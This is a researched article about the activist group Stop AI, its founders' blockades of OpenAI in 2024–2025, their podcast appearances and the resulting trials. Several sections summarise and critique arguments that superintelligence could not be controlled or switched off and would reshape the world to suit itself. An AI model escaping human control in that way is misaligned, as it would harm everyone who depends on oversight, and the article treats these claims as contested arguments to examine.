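# Stop AI's founders on their OpenAI blockades in the For Humanity interviews

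## The interviews, the founders and the podcast

Stop AI is a small activist group, founded in 2024 and based in Oakland, California, that seeks a permanent ban on developing artificial general intelligence. Between October 2024 and February 2025, its members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, and police arrested some of them for it. Two of the founders, Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, spoke publicly for the campaign and became defendants in the criminal case that followed. During the same months, John Sherman, a former television journalist who hosts the podcast *For Humanity*, was sending his listeners to the group's website.

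Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. OpenAI says it aims to develop AGI so that it "benefits all of humanity", according to KQED's late 2025 report *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. Stop AI wants the government to shut that work down immediately.

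The founders do not clearly distinguish AGI from superintelligence. In a July 2025 press release, Stop AI (2025) treated AGI as another name for "smarter-than-human AI", which is already close to superintelligence. Two months later, Reichstadter used the word superintelligence when he explained the group's founding principle. The distinction makes some difference to what they are asking for, because a ban on AGI would halt development earlier than a ban on superintelligence. Yet the danger the founders usually describe comes from a machine that surpasses people, not one that merely equals them.

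Civil disobedience is the open, nonviolent breaking of a law in protest by people who accept arrest for it. It differs from sabotage because it is done openly, and from ordinary lawbreaking because the protesters accept arrest. A blockade here means a simple form of civil disobedience in which protesters stand, sit or lie in front of an office entrance until the police take them away.

### John Sherman and *For Humanity*

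Sherman began the podcast in the autumn of 2023. That November, a friend of his wrote for Brockel Press (2023) that Sherman had a distinguished career in television news before opening his company, Storyfarm, and had won a Peabody Award at the age of 29, an Alfred I. duPont-Columbia Award and a national Emmy. The friend was not a neutral judge, but the outline of Sherman's career is undisputed, and he mentions the same awards when he introduces himself to listeners.

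The AI Risk Network, which now publishes *For Humanity*, describes the podcast as "solely about the threat of human extinction from AGI". The podcast is for people without a technical background, and its description promises to name the "heroes and villains" of the story. In his notes to the first episodes, which the AI Risk Network still hosts, Sherman writes that the program is neither journalism nor opinion. By August 2024 he was also calling it "a long form public service announcement", which is probably the most accurate label, since he had left reporting and was trying to warn people.

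His own estimate of the chance of doom was 75 percent at the start of a September 2024 episode with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and the podcaster Liron Shapira. By an episode that the AI Risk Network published in September 2026, his estimate had been as high as 85 percent and had come down to about 70. Since the blockades, the podcast has expanded to cover data centers, lost jobs and emotional attachment to chatbots, though extinction remains its main theme.

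Sherman also took part in the movement he was covering. In December 2024, for episode 56, he went to Washington with two people from PauseAI and lobbied House and Senate staff for regulation. PauseAI is a movement founded in 2023 that seeks a halt to more powerful AI until someone can build it safely. In March 2025 he interviewed Anthony Aguirre, the executive director of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology, and asked him for $10 million to fund media projects that Sherman would direct. By May Sherman was director of public engagement at the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit in the field.

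His support for Stop AI was just as open. The trailer for episode 50, dated October 14, 2024, included an invitation to join the group. On the site Play Podcasts, every listed episode of The AI Risk Network's *For Humanity* from episode 56 (December 19, 2024) to episode 64 (April 22, 2025) included the line "SUPPORT STOP AI" and a link, next to a matching line for PauseAI. So the appeals ran through the second half of the blockade campaign and for about two months after it.

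A founder of Stop AI who sat down with Sherman would therefore have been talking to a supporter. Such an interview still has value as evidence, because people often explain their reasons more fully to someone who already shares the premise, but it is a poor test of those reasons. According to the notes to the Aguirre interview, Sherman did press his guest with an uncomfortable question, but it pushed the institute to do more. He asked what it was waiting for, given how much money it had. The only explicit limit he set was on violence, which he ruled out without exception in the notes to a June 2025 episode. That limit allows nonviolent blockades.

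### Kirchner, Reichstadter and the break with PauseAI

More is on record about Reichstadter's life before activism than about Kirchner's. He was 45 in September 2025 and had run a jewelry business in Florida. Zhou (2025), in *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco*, reported that he put a 20-year career on hold and moved to San Francisco in 2022 to warn people about advanced AI. That was two years before Stop AI existed.

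Zhou's article was prompted by a hunger strike that Reichstadter held outside the headquarters of Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, several months after the last blockade. He counted the days on a blackboard on the pavement. The San Francisco Standard (2025) reported that a second activist, Trazzi, announced his own strike against Google DeepMind and declared his support for Reichstadter's. Unlike a blockade, a hunger strike obstructs nobody and endangers only the striker. Reichstadter's strike is relevant here mainly because it led him to give interviews in which he discussed Stop AI as well as Anthropic.

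Kirchner appears in the record almost entirely as a spokesman. KQED interviewed him at a protest outside OpenAI in February 2025, and Stop AI's press release that July listed him, Reichstadter and Derek Allen as contacts and co-founders. The AI safety organizer Remmelt Ellen also helped found the group, but the release does not list him as a contact. Stop AI expelled Kirchner in late 2025. He then disappeared and was still missing in July 2026. As a result, the record contains much less retrospective comment on the campaign from him than from Reichstadter.

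Both men had been active in PauseAI but broke with it because they wanted to use civil disobedience. In 2024, they and the other founders set up a separate group to practice it.

Reichstadter later described the difference differently in *Day 16 Hunger Strike*, a September 2025 interview. He said Stop AI's core principle was that superintelligence is "inherently too dangerous of a technology ever to be built", and contrasted this with PauseAI's position that nobody should build it until they can do so safely. Here he distinguished the two groups by their goals, without bringing up their methods.

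These disagreements are separate. Someone could pursue a permanent ban only by writing to legislators, or sit down in a doorway to demand a temporary pause. The difference in aims may also be smaller than it sounds. Kirchner told KQED that there is no way to prove that something smarter than people will stay safe forever. If he is right, PauseAI's condition can never be met, and a pause until AI is safe would amount to a permanent ban. The groups would still disagree about whether to say so at the outset and whether to break the law over it. Stop AI's willingness to break the law led its members to block OpenAI's doors, so the disagreement over tactics explains the blockades better than Reichstadter's later statement of principle does.

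Sherman gave airtime to both organizations. On October 8, 2024, he published a conversation with Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI's American branch, about why the movement against superintelligence was still so small when, by his account, polls showed that 60 to 80 percent of the public opposed building it. Within a week he was inviting listeners to join Stop AI.

### Tracing the interviews

No recording or transcript of Kirchner or Reichstadter on *For Humanity* has been found. The AI Risk Network's show notes on Play Podcasts for August 2024 to May 2026 do not name either man as a guest. They mention Reichstadter once, by his first name, in the notes to episode 69 (September 10, 2025). Sherman's guests in that episode were Michael and Dennis, two hunger strikers speaking from outside DeepMind's London headquarters, and the notes credit "Guido's protest in San Francisco" as their inspiration.

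The same list is missing episodes 49, 55 and 60, and has only the trailer for episode 43. Nothing in the notes explains these gaps. Not all of them relate to Stop AI, since episode 43 was due to feature an engineer discussing the case for AI.

Episode 49 is the most promising of them. It would have come out between October 8 and October 21, 2024, the dates of the full episodes on either side. An unconfirmed lead gives its title as "Go To Jail To Stop AI", but a search for that title finds no page, so the guests and running time are unknown. In the trailer for episode 50, an interview with the head of the forecasting platform Metaculus, the "learn more" link went to Stop AI's website. When the full episode appeared a week later, the link in that position went to Metaculus. The first link may well have been left over from the notes to the previous episode, which would fit an episode 49 about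 Stop AI. This is the only support for the lead, and it is weak and circumstantial. It also doesn't show what anyone said.

Episode 55 may be *Near Midnight in Suicide City*, a feature-length documentary Sherman made about a trip to San Francisco to meet people who were devoting their lives to warning about AI, but this match is unconfirmed. A short post recommending the film, also titled *Near Midnight in Suicide City* (Colbourn, 2024), shows that it was on YouTube by December 6, 2024, between episode 54 on November 25 and episode 56 on December 19. The post mentions neither an episode number nor Stop AI. The film could well include the founders, since it is about people in San Francisco trying to prevent an AI catastrophe and came out during the blockades, but that is a guess. There is no lead for episode 60, which belongs between February 11 and March 12, 2025.

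The dates matter because the same sentence means different things at different points in the campaign. A founder who said before the first blockade that arrests would wake up the public was describing a plan, but if he said it in March 2025, he was judging the result. An interview in episode 49 could fall before or after the first blockade, depending on the day it was recorded, because both date from October. Anything in the December film would come from the middle of the campaign, when the founders had some experience of arrest but no verdict from a court. Episode 60 would fall at the end of the blockades or just after them. The episodes next to the three gaps run from a little over an hour to almost two and a half hours, so an interview in any of the gaps could have been long.

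Without recordings, the founders' views have to come from what they said and wrote elsewhere. Kirchner spoke to KQED in February 2025, during the period of the blockades, but he discussed why AGI is dangerous, not whether the blockades were working. Stop AI's July 2025 press release, Reichstadter's interview on the sixteenth day of his hunger strike, and a statement quoted by KQED in late 2025, claiming that "nonviolently blocking the doors of OpenAI" had drawn worldwide attention, all came after the last blockade. The founders made these later statements with a trial pending or in prospect, when they had reason to present the blockades as both necessary and effective. A conversation with Sherman in October 2024 would have been free of at least that pressure.

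## Why the founders said blocking OpenAI was justified

Stop AI's founders explained themselves in pieces, through a bullhorn, at press conferences and in interviews. The fullest written version is a proposal in which Stop AI told governments what it wanted from them. It carries no date, but it quotes a remark that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made on November 8, 2024, and mentions OpenAI's o3 model, which the company announced that December. The group must therefore have finished it midway through the blockades or later. None of the founders put the case as a numbered list, but it comes to this:

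1. OpenAI is trying to build AGI.
2. Nobody can ensure that AGI will stay safe forever.
3. The people building it admit that it could kill everyone.
4. Lawful protest alone will not stop them in time.
5. So people may obstruct the work, and perhaps must, as long as they use no violence.

Few people would dispute that OpenAI is trying to build AGI, which the company defines, according to KQED, as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". OpenAI promises broadly to benefit all of humanity. Altman was more specific in a February 2023 essay, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, writing that AGI could increase abundance, speed up the economy and help scientists make discoveries.

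Stop AI answered this kind of reasoning in its proposal, arguing that it made no sense to build AGI for benefits such as curing cancer or fixing climate change without proof that AGI would stay safe forever. That argument depends on whether the demand for proof is reasonable. If the danger turned out to be small, a long delay would also have victims, such as patients whom an earlier cure would have saved.

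### What the builders admit

The closest thing to the founders' case on *For Humanity* is Sherman's own argument. In his notes for the September and October 2024 episodes, which The AI Risk Network hosts, he wrote that the makers of AI "openly admit" their work could kill all humans, in as little as two years. The notes also linked to a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, which Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had signed in 2023. It called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war.

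Kirchner cited the same admission outside OpenAI on February 22, 2025. KQED recorded him saying that the company should not exist if it was trying to build something "that they admit could kill us all". Reichstadter made a similar point about Anthropic that September, when he told The San Francisco Standard that its chief executive "acknowledges" putting his life and his children's lives at risk.

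The signers did admit that extinction is possible, but someone could have signed that statement whether they put the chance at 2 percent or 90 percent. Members of Stop AI often cite the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who has given a figure of 20 percent. When the group announced its first blockade in October 2024, it cited polls in which AI experts gave 14 to 30 percent, but put the probability above 99 percent itself. The experts' figures show that many informed people see a serious risk, but the founders needed their own argument for near-certainty.

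In a later episode, from October 2025, the leading AI researcher Stuart Russell told Sherman about a conversation with the head of a major AI company. The executive had said that the best hope for a good future was a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, because only that might wake up the world. The story is secondhand and the executive is unnamed. It is also better evidence of the executive's low expectations of governments than of the odds of extinction.

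Doubts among the companies' own staff about systems they had already built would be stronger evidence that the builders see the danger than a signature from 2023. They would not support the claim that safety is impossible, because someone can think a model is unsafe and still believe the problem can be fixed. A model can also be too dangerous to release without being able to kill everybody.

### Whether anyone could keep AGI safe

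Kirchner supported his point that nobody can prove lasting safety with a comparison in his KQED interview, saying that people have wiped out many less intelligent species. Stop AI argued in its proposal that nobody should ever build AGI because no experiment could show that it will stay safe forever. Reichstadter has put less weight on what a machine might want. In UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), he said such systems could become powerful enough to control the world "even without consciousness".

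The lack of a proof that superintelligence is safe does not prove that it is dangerous. Engineers cannot prove that an airliner will stay safe forever either, and people still fly. Even *Timelines are short, p(doom) is high*, an essay calling for a worldwide stop, claims less than the founders do. It says only that safety from superintelligence "might be impossible", and treats the proofs of impossibility as work in progress. The founders' best answer is that the stakes are higher with superintelligence. Investigators learn from a plane crash and the next plane is safer, but there is, as Stop AI wrote, "no turning off a superintelligence".

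Remmelt Ellen, another co-founder, went further in October 2024 and argued that disaster is practically certain in the long run. He reasoned that an AGI would consist of code and standardized hardware, and that making and maintaining these requires conditions that would kill people, such as extreme temperatures and harsh chemicals. Some variants of the code and hardware would be copied more than others, and the ones that spread would be those whose effects on the world helped them persist. No control system could foresee and correct all of those effects, and over time the machinery would change its surroundings to suit itself, whatever goals its designers had given it.

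The step about control is weak. There are limits to what any controller can predict, but Ellen's argument requires them to be tight enough to defeat every possible safeguard, and he could point only to a project that was still trying to formalize this. Even if he is right, extinction may take a very long time. At a steady 1 percent chance per year, the cumulative probability would take about 460 years to reach 99 percent. That risk would be terrible for humanity, but it would not require anyone to blockade OpenAI immediately.

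### A permanent ban or a conditional halt

In the Consistently Candid podcast episode *Should we be engaging in civil disobedience to protest AGI development?*, Ellen, Kirchner and Reichstadter discussed why they wanted a stop and "not just a pause". Stop AI and PauseAI can agree about how dangerous AGI would be and how soon it might arrive, but they disagree about whether the problem of making it safe can be solved.

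In response to a public letter against superintelligence, Dean Ball of the Foundation for American Innovation criticized the idea of a conditional halt, asking how anyone could prove such a system safe without first building it. Marketing AI Institute called this a powerful counterargument. It is a real problem for anyone who would allow development once safety is proven. It doesn't apply to Stop AI's founders, who start from the same observation and conclude that nobody should build superintelligence at all.

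Stop AI asked for a federal agency to protect Americans from AI, and would have required the agency's members to believe that controlling AGI is impossible. Anyone persuaded otherwise by new research would no longer qualify. The agency could therefore enforce a ban, but it could hardly judge whether the reason for the ban still held.

The ban would also cover systems well below AGI. The group wanted governments to destroy every general-purpose model at least as capable as GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, beginning with any that took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. It then proposed lowering the limit to 10^12 for all neural networks, to keep ahead of more efficient methods. The proposal seems to confuse total operations, which a training limit counts, with operations per second, because it compares the lower limit with the speed of IBM's Watson computer. A modern phone can do 10^12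 operations in about a second. Read literally, the rule would outlaw almost every neural network in use, although Stop AI said it would leave room for specialized tools. The group accepted that a fast phase-out could cause infrastructure to collapse, but preferred that to extinction.

A commenter on *Stop AI*, an essay unconnected with the group, found a stop more coherent than a pause but "basically impossible" to carry out, because it would mean dismantling the supply chain for computing hardware. That is a fair objection to the demand for a permanent stop, but a weaker one to the blockades, which don't depend on the stop being permanent. If safety is merely unsolved and a company is racing ahead anyway, the case for blocking it is almost as strong.

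### How much time is left

Stop AI said the point of no return would come when AI could design new AI better than the best human researcher. Each system could then build a stronger successor, and AGI would quickly become superintelligence. To show that this was close, the group quoted industry forecasts, such as Elon Musk's April 2024 prediction that AI would be smarter than any one person the following year.

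The group admitted that these dates might be wrong, but argued that expecting AGI too soon is a less serious mistake than expecting it too late. If five years go by without AGI, "that is fine", they said, but nobody gets another chance if it arrives in one or two. In late 2025 Reichstadter compared the situation to being pushed toward a cliff when "no one knows how close that edge is". His co-defendant Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired computer science teacher, told the same KQED reporter that there was a credible risk of extinction within one to three years.

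The founders have an answer to the objection that a serious risk is not necessarily an imminent one. They argue that only the last chance to prevent the harm has to be imminent, and that this chance could pass years before the harm itself. This is a good answer, but it supports the blockades better than the ban. If the founders are wrong about the dates, a blockade will have disrupted some of OpenAI's working hours and left the protesters with criminal records, while the ban would have deprived the world of most of its AI.

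Ellen did not share the short timelines. He wrote in October 2024 that AGI within a year made "no sense" to him because a machine would first have to learn to navigate an environment far messier than a board game.

Urgency alone does not determine which method to use. PauseAI also wants to halt the race but explicitly rejects breaking the law, as Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported. In its proposal, Stop AI cited a September 2023 poll in which 63 percent of Americans wanted regulators to actively prevent superintelligence. That result gives some support to lawful methods, because a cause with a majority behind it can try to win elections. The founders instead took the poll as proof that the government was ignoring the public, and even called the government tyrannical.

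The founders hoped civil disobedience would close the gap between opinion and action. They aimed to get 3.5 percent of the population, about 12 million people in the United States, actively protesting, a threshold they took from Erica Chenoweth's research on nonviolent resistance. Stop AI itself described that research as being about overthrowing tyrannical governments, which is a different task from getting an elected government to ban a technology.

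During his hunger strike in September 2025, Reichstadter said the arrest of 5,000 schoolchildren in the 1963 children's march in Birmingham, Alabama, had led "directly" to the introduction of the Civil Rights Act. The timing supports him, since the bill was introduced within weeks, in June 1963. But Congress took another year to pass it, and the civil rights movement behind it was already large before the march.

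### Harms that AI already causes

The group objected to AI's current harms as well as the risk of extinction. Its proposal lists these harms separately, including deepfakes, scams, mass surveillance, the use of artists' work without permission and biased decisions on insurance claims. It also has separate remedies for them, and the group wanted to ban AI-generated text, images, audio and video entirely. But "our primary concern is extinction", Kirchner said in an interview that Techdirt quoted in a critical article about the group.

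Reichstadter has tended to cite both present and future harms. In a statement at the start of his hunger strike, quoted by Futurism, he wrote that AI was doing serious harm "today" and threatened greater damage "tomorrow". Kaufmyn's emphasis has varied more. In late 2025 she spoke of the end of all human life. In August 2026, Democracy Now! quoted her giving surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and killings as reasons.

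Evidence of present-day harms is easier to produce, and nobody can dismiss these harms as remote, so the founders planned to rely on them in court as part of a necessity defense. But they are weaker grounds for a blockade in other ways. Writers can sue over copyright and legislators can restrict surveillance, so it is harder to claim that no lawful remedy will come in time. These harms are also no reason for a permanent ban on AGI in particular, since deepfakes and biased software do not require it.

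### From the danger to the door

Reichstadter stated the moral conclusion most fully in February 2025, just before he locked a chain through the handles of OpenAI's front doors. He said people have a right to protect their own lives and the lives of those they love, and therefore a "right of necessity to take nonviolent direct action" against an imminent threat. By late 2025 he was telling KQED that such action was "our responsibility" and fell on everyone who understood the threat. A duty that broad would also bind the members of PauseAI. It is much harder to defend than a right, because people who fully accept the danger may still think that lobbying or research does more good.

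Both versions depend on the blockade achieving something, and the founders gave two accounts of what it would achieve. Kirchner told the crowd that day that they would try to prevent OpenAI from building AGI. Stop AI claimed in its proposal that a small group could "very easily" stop development by repeatedly barricading offices and data centers, but it also described the purpose there as raising public awareness. The February protest fits the second account far better because it took place on a Saturday, when OpenAI's offices were closed.

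One objection to the blockades was that if they slowed OpenAI down, Anthropic, Google or a Chinese company could move ahead, and the world might be no safer. Stop AI replied that the leading companies were all American, so the work of stopping them had to begin in the United States. Afterward, it said, it would help people in China and Russia resist their own governments peacefully. It also cited a poll in which 67 percent of Americans supported limits on powerful models even at the risk of falling behind China.

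None of this explains how obstructing OpenAI alone would hold back its American competitors. *Stop AI Now*, another essay from outside the group, describes a more realistic order of events, in which the United States government decides to stop and then negotiates with China and other powers. The author expects that to be slow, though a pause in the United States alone could come faster. A blockade could contribute to either outcome only by changing public opinion, so the founders' argument is stronger when they present blockades as a way of getting attention. They are then claiming less, however, because they no longer say that the people in the doorway are preventing the harm themselves.

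Stop AI's limit on violence also depends on results. The group promised that it would never turn violent and would condemn anyone who did. Its stated reason was that "violence will not work", and it cited Chenoweth's finding that nonviolent campaigns succeed about twice as often. The proposal contains no argument that violence would be wrong even if it worked. A reader who accepted that everyone was about to die, and then lost faith in peaceful protest, would find no other reason in it to refrain from violence.

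## The blockades, the arrests and the plan to win in court

Stop AI announced that at noon on October 21, 2024, its members would sit down at the entrance gate of OpenAI's office at 575 Florida Street, in San Francisco's Mission District, and stay until the police arrested them. Four months later, they chained the doors of a different OpenAI building. That protest led to the only jury verdict reported so far.

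### From Florida Street to Mission Bay

The blockades began in September 2024, slightly earlier than Reichstadter's dates of "from October to February". According to Techdirt, the activists blocked the road in front of OpenAI on September 12 and an entrance on September 24. Kirchner and Reichstadter faced charges over both actions and another on October 21. Techdirt gives January 6, 2025, as the trial date for all three, but that was probably an early hearing, since Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Kaufmyn was the first member of the group to stand trial in San Francisco.

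Despite the charges, members protested outside OpenAI again on January 10, apparently without blocking anything. On Saturday, February 22, 2025, they went to the company's new headquarters on Third Street in Mission Bay, near the Chase Center arena. Mayor Daniel Lurie spoke at the building's opening 16 days later.

The San Francisco District Attorney's press release *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors* gives the fullest official account of that day, based on evidence from Kaufmyn's trial. The protesters chained and locked the front door and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called 911 and asked the police to remove them. Officers told the group that they were on private property and could go on protesting if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. The protesters refused, and the police cited them and cut the chain.

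Accounts differ on whom the police detained. KQED, which had a reporter there, named Reichstadter and Kaufmyn among several people detained. Techdirt reported three arrests and, citing the student newspaper Golden Gate Xpress, named the people in the police van as Reichstadter, Derek Allen and Jacob Freeman. Both accounts could be right if officers gave Kaufmyn a citation without putting her in the van. Neither outlet names Kirchner among those detained, although he addressed the crowd through a bullhorn.

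The offices were closed that day, so the protesters obstructed very little. Levy (2025), in *Trial for Stop-AI activists begins*, reported that three members had chained themselves to OpenAI's doors to stop employees from going to work. That does not fit February 22, when the chain went through the door handles. None of these accounts gives the length of any blockade, but in February the police arrived soon after Reichstadter locked the door, so the obstruction probably lasted hours at most. The February blockade was the last, though the group protested at OpenAI again in April, May, July and October 2025.

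### The plan Stop AI published

After the Florida Street sit-in, the protesters planned to return and block the gate again each time they were arrested and released, until a court jailed them to await trial. At the trial they would plead necessity. If they won, Stop AI wrote, they might be able to block AI offices and data centers "to our heart's content".

Ellen, who helped organize the sit-in, was more careful. He expected an acquittal to let the protesters keep blocking OpenAI's entrances until the company stopped doing increasing harm, but he acknowledged that climate activists had tried the same defense with mixed results. He thought a small group at the gate could be a nuisance to OpenAI, but that stopping AI would require many other communities to restrict its data, uses and hardware.

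Kirchner discussed the prospect of arrest with Sherman a week before the sit-in. Techdirt's article identifies the interview as episode 49 of *For Humanity*, titled "Go to Jail to Stop AI" and dated October 14, 2024. The article's author, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, downloaded the 74-minute video before Sherman removed it from the podcast platforms and YouTube. Kirchner said that the founders did not care about their criminal records, which would not matter if everyone was going to be dead soon. The podcast's post promoting the episode also quoted him as wanting to find "an aggressive prosecutor" who would charge OpenAI's executives with attempted murder, and as saying, "What I want to do is get on the news."

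Kirchner was speaking from experience, since by then the group had already blocked the road and an entrance in September. He seems to have wanted a platform from the courts and, eventually, a case with OpenAI's executives as the defendants. An acquittal for sitting in a doorway would have brought him closer to a platform but hardly any closer to such a case.

The cycle also depended on how the authorities reacted. California police generally release people arrested for minor offenses with a citation, a written order to appear in court, perhaps many months later. They issued citations on February 22. To reach remand, the group would have had to return to the doors so often that a judge lost patience, but Techdirt lists no blockade between October 21 and February 22.

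### What necessity requires in California

Necessity excuses a crime that someone commits to prevent a worse harm. In California the defendant has to prove it, though only to the standard of more likely than not. The state's standard jury instruction, CALCRIM No. 3403, sets out six requirements:

1. The defendant acted in an emergency, to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to someone.
2. The defendant had no adequate legal alternative.
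3. The act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided.
4. The defendant actually believed that the act was necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would have believed the same in those circumstances.
6. The defendant did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The necessity defense fails if any one of these points fails. Before a jury can consider it, the judge decides whether there is enough evidence on each point, and can refuse to instruct the jury on necessity if there is not.

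The February blockade shows how difficult this would be. An emergency usually means something like a passenger who will die unless the driver speeds to the hospital. Even if, as the founders argued, only the last chance to prevent extinction had to be imminent, a jury would need some reason to think that chance was close on February 22, 2025. The present-day harms that Stop AI also planned to raise are already happening, but the defendants would have had to explain which of those harms chaining OpenAI's door could prevent.

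To show that the protesters had a legal alternative, the prosecution could point to the officers' offer to let them protest on the sidewalk. That would have been lawful and carried the same message to the same building from a few feet away. The defense could reply that lawful protest was not an adequate alternative because it had not stopped OpenAI. But the blockade did not stop OpenAI either, so it would also fail a test based on whether a method ends the danger.

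The defendants had a stronger argument that they had not created a greater danger, because the offices were closed, the police soon arrived, and extinction is a far greater harm than anything likely to happen at that door. Still, a locked exit can kill people in a fire, and District Attorney Brooke Jenkins said after the verdict that the jury had rejected the idea that protesters can "endanger public safety as a means to an end". It would be hard to argue that a jeweler, a former electrical technician and a retired teacher had contributed to the emergency they feared.

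There is little doubt that Reichstadter and Kirchner were sincere. Reichstadter had left two teenage children in Miami to join the campaign, and Kirchner, who moved from Seattle, had spent four months in a homeless shelter. But the law requires a narrower belief, that this particular act was necessary to prevent the harm. Kirchner's remark about getting on the news would have helped a prosecutor at his trial. So would the three co-defendants' statements to KQED in late 2025, when they readily admitted blocking the company's business and said they were going to court to raise awareness.

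At Kaufmyn's trial the defense called Stuart Russell as an expert witness, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*. An expert of his standing could persuade jurors that a reasonable person could fear advanced AI. It is much less clear how any AI expert could show that chaining a closed office would reduce the danger. This connection between the act and the harm was the weakest part of the defense, and more evidence about the harm would not strengthen it.

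Federal courts have rejected similar defenses for related reasons. *United States v. Schoon* (1991) concerned protesters who had disrupted a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, over American policy in El Salvador. The federal appeals court for the western states ruled that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law other than the one being protested. It reasoned in part that such protesters can always appeal to Congress. Stop AI was not protesting trespass law, so its blockades were also indirect. The ruling does not bind California's courts on state charges, but it shows how skeptical judges can be of the necessity defense.

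An acquittal would not have set a precedent for later cases. California's trial courts must follow the published decisions of higher courts, and an acquittal does not lead to one because the prosecution cannot appeal it. Prosecutors could not have tried the same people again for February 22. But another blockade would have been a separate offense, with a new jury and new evidence about whether there was an emergency and what else the protesters could have done. OpenAI could also have sued for an injunction ordering them to keep away, whatever the jury had decided. An acquittal might have made the district attorney less willing to prosecute the next blockade, but it would not have given the group a right to keep blocking doors.

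### Altman's subpoena and Reichstadter's return to jail

The case took a long time to reach a jury. Techdirt gives October 20, 2025 as the first day of the jury trial of Kirchner, Reichstadter, Kaufmyn and Allen, but Levy reported that the court set a new trial date of December 5 at a hearing on November 21. The court then moved the trial to January 29, 2026.

On November 3, 2025, a member of the defense team walked onto the stage of the Sydney Goldstein Theater in San Francisco, where Altman was appearing with the basketball coach Steve Kerr, and served Altman with a subpoena to testify. The defense hoped to use Altman's own words. Kaufmyn liked to quote his statement that the worst outcome of AI development would be "lights out for all of us". Testimony of that kind could have helped show that the danger was serious and that fearing it was reasonable, but it would have done little to show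 that the protesters had no legal alternative.

Altman's lawyers asked the court to throw out the subpoena. On November 21, Judge Maria Evangelista left that decision to the trial judge. Kaufmyn later told Gazetteer SF that the subpoena had been quashed in December and that her lawyers hoped to reissue it. She said it would be "more than appropriate" for Altman to testify if the judge allowed the necessity defense. He almost certainly did not testify, since no account of the trial mentions him as a witness and his appearance would have been major news.

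After Reichstadter's earlier arrest, a judge had ordered him to stay away from OpenAI's premises. He announced on X on December 3, 2025 that he would continue to protest there, and the next day police arrested him outside the headquarters for allegedly violating the order. San Francisco County Jail was still holding him without bond on December 5, the day the trial had been due to start.

This was the closest the campaign came to the sequence in its published plan, with a founder returning to OpenAI until the authorities kept him in jail. But it happened more than nine months after the last blockade, and by then he had left Stop AI over internal disputes. Because of the order, prosecutors no longer needed to show that he had obstructed anybody, only that he had gone back. A necessity defense to that accusation would have to explain why he needed to be on OpenAI's premises that Thursday.

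### The verdict on Kaufmyn

Kaufmyn went on trial alone in 2026, on charges from the February blockade only. She told Gazetteer SF that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity. The judge had not yet agreed to allow it, and Kaufmyn guessed that the trial would last about ten days if he did and less if not. She faced up to a year in jail but expected closer to 30 days.

The San Francisco District Attorney announced her conviction on June 9, 2026, more than 15 months after the blockade. The jury found her guilty of four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. The district attorney's office described the last offense as refusing to disperse "at a riot". The blockade was a sit-in, but the statute covers unlawful assemblies as well as riots.

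It is not entirely clear whether the jurors could consider necessity. The Israeli news site ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* ("First in the World", 2026) reported that the jury was not persuaded that her fear justified breaking the law, which suggests they weighed the argument. Russell's testimony points the same way, since an AI expert's evidence would have little bearing on whether someone sat in front of a locked door. Neither fact is conclusive, because a judge can hear the evidence for necessity and then refuse to instruct the jury on it. The district attorney's announcement does not mention the defense. Most likely, the jurors heard at least part of the case for necessity and convicted her anyway. Kaufmyn said that, given Russell's testimony, she was surprised they had found her guilty on all four counts.

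One of the four convictions may have been thrown out. Mishaan told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert dismissed the charge of interfering with a business "because of first amendment issues". This is plausible, since the statute exempts constitutionally protected activity. In August, Democracy Now! still listed interfering with a business among her convictions, but it may have missed the dismissal or been referring loosely to the trespassing count, which also involves an intent to interfere with business.

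The judge sentenced Kaufmyn to 14 days in jail and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters. She could work off her fines and fees with 128 hours of community service. Each day in custody counted as two, so she would serve only seven days, which is why IBTimes UK's *'Regain Your Humanity'* (2026) called it a seven-day sentence. She began it on August 14, 2026.

Democracy Now! said Kaufmyn was probably the first person imprisoned for protesting the development of AI. Reichstadter had been held in the same jail eight months earlier while awaiting trial, so Kaufmyn is more precisely the first person known to have served a sentence for such a protest. Her punishment was lighter than she had expected. The 20-yard stay-away order mattered more for the published plan, because it rules out sitting in a doorway but still allows protest within sight of the building. Mishaan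 said they would challenge the order.

The other cases have no reported verdict. In February 2026, UnHerd reported that Reichstadter was out of jail and awaiting trial. He later joined Kaufmyn on the steps of City Hall on the morning her trial opened. Kirchner disappeared before the November 21, 2025 hearing, and Judge Evangelista issued a warrant for his arrest when he failed to appear. Allen's status is harder to establish because Techdirt listed him as a defendant for the October 2025 trial date, but by December KQED was naming only Kirchner, Reichstadter and Kaufmyn.

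## How the founders judged the campaign and what followed

Reichstadter is the only one of the two founders on record saying whether the blockades worked. On December 5, 2025, KQED reported his view that blocking OpenAI's doors had "gotten attention around the world" and was the reason Altman had received a subpoena. He did not mention any failures.

Kirchner's known remarks about the campaign all concern what he hoped would happen, and he is not known to have assessed the results. He told Sherman that he wanted news coverage and a prosecution of OpenAI's executives, and in February 2025 he invited everyone who objected to the company's work to join. He got the coverage, but the group stayed small, and the district attorney prosecuted the protesters instead of the executives.

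The closest thing to a judgment of the campaign is secondhand. In November 2025, Stop AI said that Kirchner had renounced nonviolence. If so, he had lost faith in the principle behind the blockades. But the group had just expelled him, and it did not say in its statement whether he thought blocking doors had failed or only that there was no longer time for it to work.

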